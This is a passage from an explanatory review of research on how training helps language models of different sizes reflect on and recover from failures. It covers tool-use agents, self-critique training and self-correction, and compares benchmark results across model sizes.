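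The training carried over to some other tasks. After learning from reflections on BIG-bench, the 8B model scored 52.0% on LogiQA, up from 36.2%. It gained nothing in maths, and its score on second attempts at programming fell from 45.8% to 36.2%. If the model had learned a general skill of diagnosing failures, the gains should have spread more widely. A habit of switching to another option would help mainly on multiple-choice tasks.

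### Longer tasks

In *Agent-Reflex*, Dong, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 8B to use software tools over many turns. They built 557 simulated services, made some tools return errors, and collected attempts from nine models with 4 to 284 billion parameters. Another model compared successful and failed attempts, marked where the failed ones first went wrong, and wrote a rule for recovering. Qwen3 8B then practised continuing from the failed attempts with the rule in its prompt, and learned from the successful recoveries with the rule removed.

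Training raised the 8B model's average score on five benchmarks from 40.2 to 58.6, slightly above the 57.7 of a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model without this training. Prompting the 8B model to use Reflexion gave only 44.7. But an 8B model trained in a similar range of simulated services, without the reflection training, scored 53.6, so practice with tools may account for most of the gain. The reflection training still seems to have helped. When Dong and colleagues removed the practice at recovering from a wrong turn, the agent's score on a benchmark with unreliable tools and users fell from 45.9 to 41.3.

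This training gave the model much more than pass or fail feedback, and larger models supplied some of the successful examples. It shows that a small model can learn to recover from failures that others have diagnosed, which is easier than learning to diagnose failures from pass or fail results alone.

### Models that are too small

The training does not work for every model. Bensal and colleagues tried Qwen models with 0.5 billion parameters and Llama 3.2 1B, but left them out of the results because they were so poor at both answering and reflecting. Llama 3.2 3B could not learn to correct itself in function calling, although it improved somewhat in Countdown. Since 1.5B Qwen models learned both tasks, the minimum size depends on the model and the task.

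In *Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) found a limit at 1.5 billion parameters with another method. Each model criticised its own solutions. A program checked the critiques against the answer key, and the model trained only on those that reached the right conclusion. For comparison, the researchers trained the same models on an equal number of correct solutions the models had written. The table shows average accuracy on three sets of maths problems and one of science questions, with no feedback and no retry.

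| Model | Before | Trained on its own solutions | Trained on its own critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 42.0% | 41.7% | 42.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | 58.5% | 59.1% | 61.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 14B | 68.1% | 68.6% | 69.8% |

The 1.5B model gained only half a point. Wang and colleagues suggest that small models may lack the capacity to use their own critiques. The 7B model gained more than the 14B one, so the benefit didn't keep growing with size.

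The limit also depended on the training. Wang and colleagues followed the critiques with reinforcement learning, in which GPT-4o scored how truthful, specific and useful the model's reflections were. This added 3.4 points for both the 7B model and another 1.5B model, which had gained only 0.1 from critiques. Small models may write critiques too poor to learn from, but still learn when a stronger model picks out the good ones.

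### Abilities that models have but seldom use

Training can work quickly if it only has to bring out an ability the model already has. In another test by Wang and colleagues, the 7B model revised another model's answers to 30 competition problems. Before training, it corrected one wrong answer and made two right answers wrong, which left 20% of the answers right, although it could solve 56% of the problems from scratch. After both kinds of training, it corrected nine answers and made one wrong.

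Tsui found that training data is one reason models fail to correct errors in their own answers that they would correct in a user's message. Words such as "wait" and "however", which often introduce a correction, are rare in the examples that teach ordinary models to answer questions. In two collections of examples written by reasoning models, the typical example contains 30 such words in one collection and 170 in the other.

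Tsui then trained Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples from one of these collections. The training cut the model's shortfall in correcting its own errors by 76%, even on maths, which made up less than 2% of the examples. The model had evidently learned to make corrections it was already capable of.

DeepSeek trained a version of the 8B model on about 600,000 such examples, and it had a smaller shortfall than the ordinary Llama 3.3 70B on two of the three tests. However, on grade-school maths problems with a planted error, it reached the right answer 60% of the time, compared with 92% for a 70B model with the same training. The training made both models try to correct the error, but the larger one succeeded much more often.

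In *From Emergence to Control*, Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) found that Qwen2.5 1.5B, before any training in reasoning, reconsidered its own work in only 0.6% of its answers to maths problems. When they gave it the beginning of a reasoning model's solution, cut off just before that model wrote "wait", it reflected in 18.6% of cases. Some of the increase may come from imitating the reasoning model's style, and the figures don't show whether the reflection helped.

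More reflection may add little accuracy. In *ReflCtrl*, Yan, Sun and colleagues (2025) adjusted reasoning models' internal activity to make them reflect more or less. Making an 8B model reflect more on grade-school maths more than doubled the length of its reasoning but raised its accuracy by only 0.16 points. Making it reflect less cut the length by almost half and lowered accuracy by 1.75 points, while a 32B model lost only 0.14 points. In a comparison of 1.5B, 7B and 14B models from one family, the larger ones also lost less accuracy when they reflected less. One would expect the opposite if larger models depended more on reflection, although these models were not told that they had failed.

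### What training shows about size

Size does not seem to determine whether a model can improve after a failure, at least above one or two billion parameters. Ordinary small models often do badly because they have had little training in correcting themselves, and a modest amount can change that. A larger model still has an advantage when the correction requires knowledge or skill that the smaller one lacks, but that advantage would also show up in its first attempts.

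It is less certain that training teaches models to diagnose their mistakes. The clearest signs that it does are that models trained with SCoRe repair more programs and that training on pairs of reflections improves results. In other cases, most of the improvement could come from learning the task.

*Retroformer* trains a model to write reflections for an actor whose parameters stay fixed, so the actor cannot learn the task through training. This setup offers a way to test whether a small model has learned to reflect or has only learned the task. The trained small model would write notes on the actor's failures, and a program would remove any note that contains the answer. If the actor does better with a note about its own failure than with one about a different failure on the same kind of task, the small model has learned something about diagnosing failures. If both notes help equally, it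 has learned to give good general advice.
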